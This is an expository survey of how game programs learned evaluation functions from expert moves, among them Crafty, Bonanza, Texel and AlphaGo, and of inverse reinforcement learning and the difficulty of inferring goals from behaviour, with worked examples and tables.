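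A second run, which started from Hyatt's weights, gave clearer evidence that raising τ could weaken play. Tuning raised τ from 0.42 to 0.51 in 150 iterations, but the tuned program's score against the original fell from 52.5% at iteration 50 to 34.2% at iteration 125, then recovered to 42.5% by the end. The king safety weight had risen to almost four times its normal value. Together with a change in a related weight, this made the program protect its own king and disregard its opponent's.

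Gomboc and colleagues traced the problem to the mix of positions. The sample had 154,902 positions with a decisive advantage for White but only 37,980 with a slight advantage for Black, so the program could raise τ by ordering the common grades well at the expense of the rare ones. When they used equal numbers of each grade, the king-safety problem disappeared and the program played about as well as its opponent in most matches. They also reduced the search effort in this run, so the balanced sample may not account for the whole difference.

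Tuning another weight showed that accurate judgements can be the wrong target. Hyatt had made Crafty avoid positions with many blocked pawns, because humans play them better than programs do. The annotators didn't regard such positions as bad in themselves, so tuning lowered the penalty. The change had no visible effect when Crafty played a copy of itself with the same weakness, but it might have made Crafty lose games against people.

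### Bonanza and Minimax Tree Optimization

The largest gains came in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. This gives players many more legal moves than in chess and makes a lead in material less important, so a program depends more on the rest of its evaluation function. Kunihito Hoki started writing the program Bonanza in 2004, and it won the World Computer Shogi Championship in May 2006. Hoki published an early version of its learning method in Japanese that year. Hoki and Kaneko later described a more developed version, Minimax Tree Optimization.

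For each pair of moves, x is the searched score of the expert's move minus that of the alternative, and the penalty is

T(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−ax)) with the sign of x reversed, or 1/(1 + e^(ax))

The constant a is 0.0273, on a scale where a pawn is worth roughly 120 points. The table compares this penalty with Nitsche's count and Marsland's squares.

| Lead of the expert's move | Count | Squares | Minimax Tree Optimization |
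|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −100 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.94 |
| −300 | 1 | 90,000 | 1.00 |

Moving a pair from −50 to 50 lowers T by 0.59, but moving one from −300 to −200 lowers it by only 0.004. Training therefore concentrates on close decisions and almost ignores moves that the program misjudges badly, much like the Deep Thought option that applied less force to bigger errors. The log loss gives the most weight to badly misjudged moves, which is better if the expert is right, and worse if the expert blundered or saw something that the features can't represent.

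If two masters disagree in the same position, one playing a over b and the other b over a, the penalties under T are T(x) and T(−x), which always add up to 1. The pair therefore has no effect on the weights, whereas the log loss would pull the two scores together.

The training repeats a short cycle:

1. Search each legal move in each training position and record the last position of its line. Most experiments used a one-ply search and then followed captures.
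2. For each weight, work out whether raising it would increase or reduce the total penalty.
3. Move the weight by a fixed step of 1 in the better direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of 32 times before searching again, because searching takes most of the time.

The fixed step matters because the slopes for common and rare features can differ by a factor of more than ten million. If each step were proportional to the slope, a step small enough for the pawn's weight would leave a rare feature's weight almost unchanged. Hoki and Kaneko showed this by training only the 13 piece values on 1,000 games. Tesauro's method mostly adjusted the pawn's value for the first 10 iterations and took about 100 to settle the values of the promoted rook and bishop. Minimax Tree Optimization settled all 13 values in 40 iterations.

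After iteration 100, Tesauro's method kept raising all the piece values while their ratios stayed the same. The expert's move already scored higher in 94% of the pairs, and larger weights reduced the penalty on those pairs without changing the order of any moves. Hoki and Kaneko prevented this inflation by requiring the 13 values to add up to 6,500. At each step, six values went up by 1, six went down by 1, and the one with the median slope stayed the same.

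The other weights have a different restriction, l1-regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to each weight's absolute value. A weight moves away from zero only if this reduces the errors by more than the added penalty. With regularisation, 96.3% of the weights in the largest function were zero after 200 iterations, compared with 0.2% without it. Without regularisation, agreement with the training games kept rising, but agreement with new games fell after about 50 iterations. This is overfitting, which may also have affected Deep Thought.

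### Forty million weights

Bonanza's full evaluation function is still a weighted sum, but it has more than forty million weights. Besides the piece values, it has a weight for each combination of a king's square with the type and square of another piece. It also has weights for combinations of both kings with another piece, and of one king with two other pieces. At most 2,800 of these weights apply to any one position, so the program can evaluate positions quickly.

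Hoki and Kaneko trained the evaluation function on 4,467,116 moves from 47,566 games, most of them between professionals. Pairing each move with its alternatives, about 82 on average, gave 368 million pairs. Training took about a week on one workstation. On positions from another 1,000 games, the program's first choice matched the expert's 37% of the time. Samuel's signature tables had reached 38% in checkers, where a player has far fewer moves to choose from.

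To compare the training methods directly, Hoki and Kaneko used a smaller function with about 61,000 weights and gave both methods the same features, starting weights and training games. Each trained version played 500 games against GPS Shogi, a strong program with mostly hand-tuned weights. The win rate rose from 11.2% to 59.4% during training with Minimax Tree Optimization, but never exceeded 19.5% with Tesauro's comparison training. The agreement rate was also much lower and less stable under comparison training. Hoki and Kaneko had tried five step sizes and kept the best, so a poor choice of step size probably doesn't explain such a large gap. But Tesauro had designed his method for fewer than 200 weights, and the result doesn't show that it would do as badly on a small function.

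The learned weights remained useful in deeper searches than those used in training. In tests at depths from two to eight plies, the full function won about 80% of its games against a copy searching one ply less. It also beat the version without the king-and-two-pieces features when both searched to the same depth, scoring 77% at depth two and 84% at depth eight, so the better evaluation function kept its advantage as the search got deeper.

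Deeper search during training helped too, as it had for Deep Thought. Hoki and Kaneko trained the 13 piece values from many random starting points, using one-ply and two-ply searches. The best values from two-ply training won 56.4% of decided games against the best from one-ply training. Values with a lower training penalty also tended to produce stronger play. The correlation between penalty and strength was −0.60 for one-ply training and −0.86 for two-ply.

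The tournament record suggests that the method changed computer shogi. In 2006, Bonanza was the only program in the championship's top five that used this kind of learning. From 2009 to 2013, all 25 top-five places went to programs that used Minimax Tree Optimization, a variant of it, or a method it had influenced. The programs also improved in other ways during those years, so the placings can't show how much the learning contributed. The most telling example is GPS Shogi, which used a hand-made evaluation function until 2008, switched to a variant of Hoki's method for 2009 and won that year's championship.

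### Why agreement helped Bonanza more

Deep Thought's team found that matching more grandmaster moves didn't make the program much stronger, while shogi programs grew stronger as they matched more expert moves. More data per weight doesn't explain the shogi result, because the shogi program Bonanza had less than Deep Thought. If Deep Thought's games provided about 30 usable moves each, it had around 260 moves for each of its 100 weights. Bonanza had one move for every ten weights, or about two and a half for each nonzero weight. The gap between training depth and playing depth isn't enough to explain the difference either, since Bonanza's one-ply training carried over well to deeper searches.

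The starting point probably explains much of the difference. Campbell's guesses for Deep Thought already contained much chess knowledge, whereas Bonanza's positional weights started at zero. Gomboc and colleagues saw both outcomes with the same program. Agreement with the annotators and playing strength rose together when they started from bad weights, until the program reached its old level. When they started from well-tuned weights, agreement still rose but the program became weaker. A program that misjudges basic things will fix many real mistakes by copying experts. A strong program has fewer to fix, and its remaining disagreements with the experts include the experts' own errors, choices between equal moves, and positions where different moves suit a person and a program.

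Hoki and Kaneko also tried their method in chess, adding 39,312 new weights to Crafty and leaving Hyatt's evaluation as it was. They trained the weights on 1.27 million moves by players rated 2,600 or more on an internet chess server. Crafty then agreed with expert moves moderately more often and solved moderately more chess problems. They reported no matches, so it isn't clear whether Crafty became stronger.

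Control over the size of the weights is another likely reason for the difference. Deep Thought's scores inflated under one version of the force and bunched together under another, and some of the changes that increased agreement may have made the weights less useful in a search. Hoki and Kaneko fixed the overall scale, penalised rare features and checked agreement on new games. Nobody applied this procedure to Deep Thought's games, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the game or the starting weights.

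The skill of the experts had a limited effect on the program's strength. Hoki and Kaneko trained versions of the full function on amateur games, using the same number of games for each level of player, and played each version against one trained on professional games. The version trained on the weakest amateurs, rated 1010 to 1279, won 33% of its games, and the one trained on the strongest won 42%. This fits Samuel's argument that random mistakes largely cancel out over many games. However, all the amateur versions started from weights learned from professional games, so the 33% overstates what the program could have learned from weak players alone.

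### From expert moves to results and engine scores

In 2014 Hoki and Kaneko knew of no chess or shogi program that had learned a decent evaluation function by regression on wins and losses. That January, Peter Österlund described how he had tuned his chess engine Texel this way, and the method soon became popular. It uses the logistic function to turn a position's score into a predicted result from 0 to 1, and adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to the game's result. If the prediction is 0.64 when White is a pawn ahead, and White wins, the error is 0.36. Unlike comparisons between moves, results give the scores a zero point and a scale, because a score of 0 has to mean equal chances. The drawback is that every position in a game gets the same label, including those before the losing mistake.

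Leading engines have since replaced most hand-designed features with neural networks. In 2020, Stockfish adopted a small, fast type of network that Yu Nasu had introduced for shogi two years earlier. Its developers train it mainly on positions labelled with engine evaluations and game results, rather than on grandmasters' choices. Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, learns from games against itself.

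Developers have also stopped relying on agreement with experts to measure progress. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a program that solves more test positions doesn't necessarily win more games, so developers play the old and new versions against each other with very short time limits. When the two are close in strength, it can take tens of thousands of games to tell which is better. Stockfish's testing system uses a statistical rule to stop a match early once the result is clear enough.

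## What choices can reveal about an expert's goals, from 1998

Programs that learned to score chess and shogi positions didn't have to learn the goal, because the rules define a win. Most tasks have no such definition. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver weighs speed against the distance to the car ahead, the distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive but doubted they could put numbers on these trade-offs.

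Stuart Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, proposed inferring the reward behind an expert's behaviour. Two years later, Russell and Andrew Ng published methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The approach is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, apply the idea to language models, because a helpful answer, like good driving, is hard to define by formula.

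### When the opponent changes

Suppose a player can set a trap or play safe. The trap wins if the opponent falls into it and loses otherwise, while the safe move always draws. The reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The expert's usual opponents fall into the trap 80% of the time, so setting it has a value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and playing safe has a value of 0. The expert sets the trap every time, and comparison training adjusts the evaluation function to score the trap higher than the safe move.

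The trap's value drops to −0.6 against stronger opponents, who fall into it only 20% of the time. An evaluation function fitted to the old choices would still pick the trap, but a program that had learned the reward could recalculate with the new percentages and play safe.

A change in the rules can also make evaluation weights wrong while leaving the reward unchanged. If chess adopted shogi's rule on reusing captured pieces, Shannon's weights would make a program misjudge positions, but a win would still be worth +1. Abbeel and Ng wrote that all of reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

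The drawback of a reward is that the program also needs time to plan and a model of how its actions affect the world before it can choose a move. With an evaluation function, it can rank the available moves immediately.

### Ng and Russell's condition

Suppose an operator moves a cart between two sites, A and B, by pressing Stay or Switch every hour. We see the operator press Switch whenever the cart is at A and Stay whenever it is at B. Each hour of delay halves a reward's value. Which rewards would make this the best behaviour?

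1. Let R_A be the reward for an hour at A and R_B the reward for an hour at B.
2. A cart at B stays there, so the value of B is R_B + R_B/2 + R_B/4 + … = 2R_B.
3. A cart at A spends one hour there and then moves to B, so the value of A is R_A + (2R_B)/2 = R_A + R_B.
4. The operator's button always leads to B and the other button always leads to A. The behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when 2R_B ≥ R_A + R_B, which simplifies to R_B ≥ R_A.

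Ng and Russell proved a general version, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when every other action a satisfies

(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P_E is a table of the probabilities of reaching each next state when the expert acts, and P_a is the same table for the other action. I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount, which is ½ for the cart. The product (I − γP_E)⁻¹R gives the value of every state if the expert carries on as before, as in steps 2 and 3. Multiplying it by P_E − P_a compares the values of the states that the two actions lead to, and the expert's action must do at least as well as the other.

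If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds. An operator with no preferences could press any button, including the ones we observed. Rewards of 7 at both sites also satisfy the condition, as do the reward pairs (0, 1), (−5, −4) and (99, 100).

Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. Their method favours rewards that make the expert's action beat the next best by a wide margin, with each reward limited in size, and it penalises large rewards so that most states get none. For the cart, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and a small penalty, this gives −1 for A and 1 for B. Nothing in the operator's behaviour indicates a dislike of A, so the −1 comes entirely from the added preferences. A large enough penalty makes all the rewards zero again.

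### Comparing whole ways of behaving

Abbeel and Ng developed the idea of a margin further. They described each state by a list of features and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of them. For any policy, they added up each feature over time, counting later steps for less. The value of the policy is then w·μ, where μ is the list of totals and w the list of weights. Their algorithm works as follows:

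1. Start with any policy and calculate its totals.
2. Find the weights that make the expert beat every policy found so far by the widest margin, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1 or less.
3. If that margin is very small, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 uses the same kind of inequality as Utgoff and Clouse's preference method, but it compares whole ways of behaving instead of single positions.

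Suppose an expert driver's totals are 8 for keeping to the middle lane and 1 for following too closely, on a scale up to 10, and a random driver's are 5 and 5. The difference is (3, −4), so the first weights are (0.6, −0.8) and the margin is 5. Reinforcement learning then finds a driver who never leaves the middle lane and follows a little too closely, with totals of 10 and 1.5. Under these weights, this driver scores 4.8 and the expert scores 4.0. In the next round, the best weights are about (−0.57, −0.82), and the margin falls to 1.56. The weight for the middle lane is now negative because the latest driver kept to it more than the expert did.

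The weights can change sign like this because the algorithm tries to match the expert's totals, not recover the expert's reward. When it stops, some mixture of the policies it has found has almost the same totals as the expert. The program can follow this mixture by picking one of the policies at random at the start. Equal totals mean equal value whatever the true weights are, so the mixture does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard. The number of demonstrations needed for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But the guarantee covers only matching the expert, and only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

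### An expert who makes mistakes

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2008) starts from a similar practical problem: demonstrating good behaviour is often easier than tuning a program to produce it. The paper treats the expert's choices as somewhat random. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a route is proportional to e raised to its total reward, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to many options. If three routes have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the expert takes them with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded routes as likely as possible.

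This solves the problem with zero rewards. Zero rewards would make all three routes equally likely, so a reward that favours the first route better explains an expert who takes it two times out of three.

Later researchers often apply the formula to each action instead of the whole route. The probability of an action is then proportional to e^(Q/λ), where Q is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets how random the expert's choices are. Under this model, the expert makes small mistakes far more often than large ones.

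### What remains undetermined

If an expert never errs and makes only isolated choices, we can learn only how the expert ranks the options. We learn more when rewards add up over time. An expert who maximizes total reward will choose 2 now and 2 later over 3 now and nothing later, because the totals are 4 and 3. Squaring the rewards would keep them in the same order but reverse this choice, because the totals would become 8 and 9. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the expert's choices, and neither does adding a constant to every reward if all courses of action last equally long.

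We can infer the size of rewards from how often an expert makes mistakes, but only relative to the noise. With a lead of 2 and λ = 1, the expert picks the better of two options 88% of the time, the same rate as with a lead of 4 and λ = 2.

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a less obvious source of ambiguity called potential-based shaping. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. Whatever the expert gains by entering a state with a high Φ is lost on leaving it or while staying there. Over an unlimited future, the additions come to −Φ(starting state) however the expert behaves, so they can't change which behaviour is best.

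The table shows three rewards for the cart. In the first, the operator gets 1 for each hour at B. The second adds shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, and the third adds shaping with Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = 2.

| Site and button | Goal: be at B | Shaped by 0 and 10 | Shaped by 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A, Stay | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| At A, Switch | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| At B, Stay | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| At B, Switch | 1 | −9 | −0.5 |

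In every column, the operator's button is worth 0.5 more than the other button once we count later rewards. An operator who makes mistakes would also make them equally often under all three rewards. In the second column, the operator loses 4 points for every hour at B, where the cart spends nearly all its time. The third column uses the values of the two sites under the first reward as its potentials. It describes an operator who has no interest in B and just dislikes pressing the other buttons. This operator makes the same choices as someone who plans ahead to reach B.

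The difference matters if someone swaps the wires, so that Stay moves the cart and Switch keeps it where it is. The best plan under the first reward still takes the cart to B, but under either of the others it takes the cart to A and leaves it there. An inferred reward can therefore become outdated, as an evaluation function can, because it may encode part of the old environment.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much stays open for an expert with this kind of randomness. If π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, the reward is

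r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state)

Here v is the value of each state, and any choice of v gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the expert's probabilities give only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free. For the cart, we need four rewards and observe two probabilities, leaving two numbers free, which correspond to Φ(A) and Φ(B).

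### Watching the expert somewhere else

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh distinguished harmless ambiguity about units and constants from ambiguity that more observation can remove. To remove the second kind, they proposed watching the same agent in several environments. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if they differ in the right way. Two agents in the same environment may also be enough if they share a reward but discount the future at different rates.

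The rewired cart is a suitable second environment for an operator with logistic errors. Any shaping that leaves the operator's behaviour unchanged with the old wiring will change it with the new wiring, unless the shaping adds the same constant everywhere. Watching the operator use both versions of the cart would rule out the second and third columns of the table.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a practical test for whether two environments differ enough. It combines their transition probabilities and discounts into one matrix and finds its rank, the number of independent columns. With n states, the two experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The matrix for the two versions of the cart has rank 3, so they pass the test.

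Rolland and colleagues also showed that no number of environments is enough to identify an expert's goals fully when the state includes something the expert can't influence, such as the weather. A farmer's choices can reveal which crops are worth planting in the rain, but not how much the farmer enjoys sunshine. This ambiguity does no harm in planning as long as the farmer can't control the weather.

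Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a usable answer from a limited number of observations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with one good state and one bad state. In the first environment, actions don't affect which state comes next. In the second, one action affects it very slightly. The two environments pass the test together, but the negative of the true reward explains the expert's choices perfectly in the first and almost perfectly in the second. In a third environment, where actions matter, a program using the negative reward would favour the bad state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are, and proved that a reward learned from two sufficiently different environments will work in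 any other.

Some environments may be better than others for teaching a reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward taught in the first grid also works in the second, but teaching only in the second leaves the reward ambiguous enough to cause failures in the first.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses where to watch the expert. It picks the environment that should reveal most about the most uncertain parts of the reward. In a test with 100 random mazes, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did after 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed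 that no reachable square was worth more than another.

Villin and colleagues also measured how well each method did in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss multiplied by 100, and lower is better. In one set of ten training environments, each differed from the others by about the same amount, while in the other set the differences were uneven.

| What the learner did | Even differences | Uneven differences |
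|---|---|---|
| Learned a reward, choosing each environment | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learned a reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copied the expert across several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With a single training environment, the learned reward did worse than plain imitation, even though transfer is supposed to be the main advantage of learning a reward. It did better only when the learner saw several environments, and choosing them carefully helped mostly when the differences between them were uneven. These environments had just 20 states, and the simulated expert made errors exactly as the learner assumed. Villin and colleagues also proved that some error will remain in any new environment that depends on a part of the reward that none of the training environments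 reveals.

### Revealed preference and discrete choice

Economists had been inferring goals from choices for decades. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, developed from 1938, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden modeled discrete choices by adding a random term to the benefit of each option. With a suitable distribution for that term, the probability of each choice follows the same exponential formula that Ziebart and colleagues later applied to routes.

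John Rust extended this approach to decisions with long-term consequences in a 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace bus engines in Madison, Wisconsin. Rust looked for the costs that would best explain when Zurcher replaced them. Economists call this kind of work "structural estimation", which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list as another name for inverse reinforcement learning.

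Economists wanted to predict what people would do under new conditions. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a model of their current habits can't predict the effects of a new policy. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial trades. Investors' current trades don't show how they would respond to the tax, unless we can work out what they want from trading.

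*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim. It pools data from many agents that have different rewards but act in the same environment, so the other agents' data can fill in what one agent never tries. This works only if a few common factors account for most of the differences between the agents' rewards.

### Separating mistakes from goals

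All these methods assume that people mostly choose what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) object that a person can fail to reach an achievable goal without wanting to fail. To infer the goal, we also have to know how the person turns goals into actions, and we can't observe that directly either.

Suppose a chess player has two moves, one that wins and one that loses, and plays the winning move. The table gives three explanations.

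| The player | Reward for a win and a loss | How the player picks a move | What a helper should play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win and reasons well | +1 and −1 | Takes the highest value | The winning move |
| Wants to lose and reasons backwards | −1 and +1 | Takes the lowest value | The losing move |
| Doesn't care | 0 and 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Either move |

The first two players have opposite goals but play the same move in every position, because reversing both the goal and the reasoning leaves the choice of move unchanged. Watching them in new environments helped with shaping, but it won't help here. No strategy does well for both players. A helper that always plays to win earns +1 from the first player and −1 from the second, while one that tosses a coin averages 0 with both.

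Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward can explain any behaviour if we are free to choose the reasoning that goes with it. Preferring the simplest explanation does little to help us tell a player who wants to win and chooses well from one who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that goal. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the reasoning. By this measure, the second player is barely more complicated than the first, since the program needs little more than two extra minus signs.

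Other poor explanations are simpler still. One is that the player gets a reward for each move actually played and never looks ahead, much like the operator in the third column of the cart table. Writing this down takes little more space than describing the behaviour itself. A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to include the person's biases and the strength of each. So a preference for simplicity may favour the wrong explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argued for this last step without proving it, and the results depend on using a reasonable programming language.

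Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. We would still have to work out what the person wants. Christiano argued that normal machine learning can't solve this, because it rewards accurate predictions, and a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. A program can outperform the person only if it has a separate account of which choices were mistakes, so he called the model of errors "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

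This objection applies when the program is supposed to do better than the expert. It doesn't affect Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, because a program that only has to match the expert can copy the expert's mistakes.

### Assumptions and other evidence

One response is to assume a particular kind of error. The logistic model assumes that better options are always more likely to be chosen, which rules out the player who reasons backwards. But real mistakes are often systematic. Suppose a player who wants to win overlooks the same kind of winning knight move 20 times out of 20. If the winning move scores 2 higher than the alternative and λ = 1, the model gives each oversight a probability of 0.12, so 20 in a row would be almost impossible. The best-fitting explanation is then that the player doesn't want to win that way.

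Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an expert can depart from the standard models before those models lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that a very slight error in the assumed behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. A better understanding of psychology would help, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate.

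Watching less skilled people can also help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that adding observations of weaker agents can greatly reduce the number of rewards that fit, because a reward must then be consistent with their shortcomings as well as the expert's success. This works because we already know which agent is best. In chess, we know this from tournament results, but ranking players by their wins already assumes that the goal is to win.

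Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Since behaviour alone can't support those judgements, people must already share some assumptions, and a program could use the same ones.

We can also ask people what they want, or have them point out their own mistakes. Samuel made a similar proposal in 1983, which was to ask checkers masters what was wrong with the moves they had rejected. Such answers would quickly expose most players who were secretly trying to lose. We would still need assumptions, because answering is also behaviour, and we have to assume that people generally know what they want and say so truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's reports about their own values can change with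 something as trivial as the order of the questions.

How much this matters depends on the task. Christiano accepts that simple models of error have worked well enough in narrow areas such as driving, where people act fairly rationally and mistakes are easy to recognise. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. A chess engine can show that a move gave up a winning position, but no comparable check can show whether a city's planners made a mistake or wanted something different.

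## Copying moves and scoring positions compared, 2006 to 2026

Copying an expert's moves and learning a score from them can be exactly the same calculation. Suppose a program scores the position after each legal move and plays move a with probability

P(a) = e^(s(a)) / (sum of e^s over all legal moves)

where s is the score. Machine-learning researchers call this a softmax policy, and the formula is Luce's extension of the Bradley-Terry model to many options. Suppose that an expert has three moves and picks B. To make B more likely, training raises its score in proportion to 1 − P(B) and lowers each of the others in proportion to its own probability. The table shows one update with a step of 0.5.

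| Move | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| B (expert's choice) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| C | −0.50 | 0.12 | −0.56 | 0.12 |

This update is imitation because it makes the program more likely to play the expert's move, and comparison training because the position the expert chose now scores above both alternatives.

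We can also turn a policy into scores by taking the logarithm of each probability. For the first set of probabilities this gives −0.60, −1.10 and −2.10, which are the original scores shifted by a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for tasks with many steps. Fitting a policy to an expert's actions gives the same answer as a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, provided the allowed rewards include the logarithms of the action probabilities under every policy the program could have learned. We learn as little about the expert's goal from such a reward as from the cart operator's supposed dislike of the other buttons. Learning a reward therefore adds something to imitation only if we restrict the reward, for example to a weighted sum of features, or use it in a new environment.

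An evaluation function is restricted in this way because each score can depend only on the resulting position. Suppose the positions after B and C can also arise from a different starting position, where A is not available. Their trained scores are still 0.83 and −0.56, so the program picks B 80% of the time. An ordinary imitation network computes move probabilities from the starting position, so it might give C the higher probability here.

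A program can also use position scores in a search, where it has to compare positions at the ends of different lines of play. An imitation network's move probabilities don't allow this comparison because they add up to 1 in every position. The best move can have a probability of 0.9 whether the position is winning or hopeless.

### Rating moves in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, with about 250 legal moves a turn. Good evaluation functions were so hard to write that many researchers tried to predict experts' moves instead. Stern, Herbrich and Graepel did so in 2006 with 181,000 games and 12 million patterns of stones. In 2007, Coulom used just 652 games and 16,780 patterns in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*.

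Coulom treated each recorded move as the winner of a competition against all the other legal moves. Each move is a team of features, and its strength is the product of the features' strengths. One move in Coulom's paper rescues a threatened group of stones (strength 11.37), is two points from the edge (1.49), is close to the last two moves (2.84 and 3.08) and is in disputed territory (1.41), so its strength is about 209. If the strengths of all the legal moves add up to 1,000, the model gives this move a probability of 21%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the model is a softmax policy with a weighted sum as its score.

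The simplest earlier programs counted how often experts played a pattern when it was available. Coulom compared this to rating chess players by the share of games they won, regardless of opponent. Coulom's method gives a feature more credit when it beats strong alternatives and less when the same move has other strong features. Samuel's feature-by-feature counts in checkers could not make these adjustments.

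Coulom's ratings, however, predict moves rather than evaluate positions. A move right next to the opponent's last stone has a strength of 4.32 for that feature, and one at the far side of the board has 0.21. The same arrangement of stones can therefore get different ratings depending on which stone was played last. Knowing the last move helps predict a person's next one, since people tend to answer it, but it doesn't help judge who is winning.

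The model ranked the expert's move first in 34.9% of 115,832 test positions. When it played its top choice, it was "terribly weak", mixing good-looking moves with huge blunders. It was far more useful inside Coulom's program Crazy Stone, which evaluated positions by playing out many random games and averaging the results. Without the model, Crazy Stone won 38% of its games against the program GNU Go on a small 9 × 9 board. Using the model to choose moves in the random games raised this to 68%, and also using it to narrow the search raised it to 91%.

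Coulom's product leaves out interactions between features, the same limitation that led Samuel to use signature tables. Xiao (2016) added these interactions in *Factorization Ranking Model for Fast Move Prediction in the Game of Go*.

### AlphaGo's two networks

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaGo kept copying moves separate from scoring positions. A policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time on new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. A copy of this network then played against previous versions of itself and adjusted its weights to win more games. The new version beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

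AlphaGo also needed a value network to estimate who was winning. Silver and colleagues first trained one on the results of the human games, but it memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network could match a position to its game and output that game's result. As in the Othello experiments, the records contained far more moves than results. At roughly 150 moves a game, 30 million positions come from only about 200,000 games.

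Silver and colleagues solved this by having the stronger policy network play itself and taking one position from each of 30 million games. The errors were then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. Game results were therefore a usable training signal, but only with more independent games than people had played.

AlphaGo's search explored the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus. The bonus was proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. For a move with a probability of 0.4, P/(1 + N) falls from 0.4 to 0.1 after three tries. The search therefore favored human-like moves early on, but eventually chose mainly by average value.

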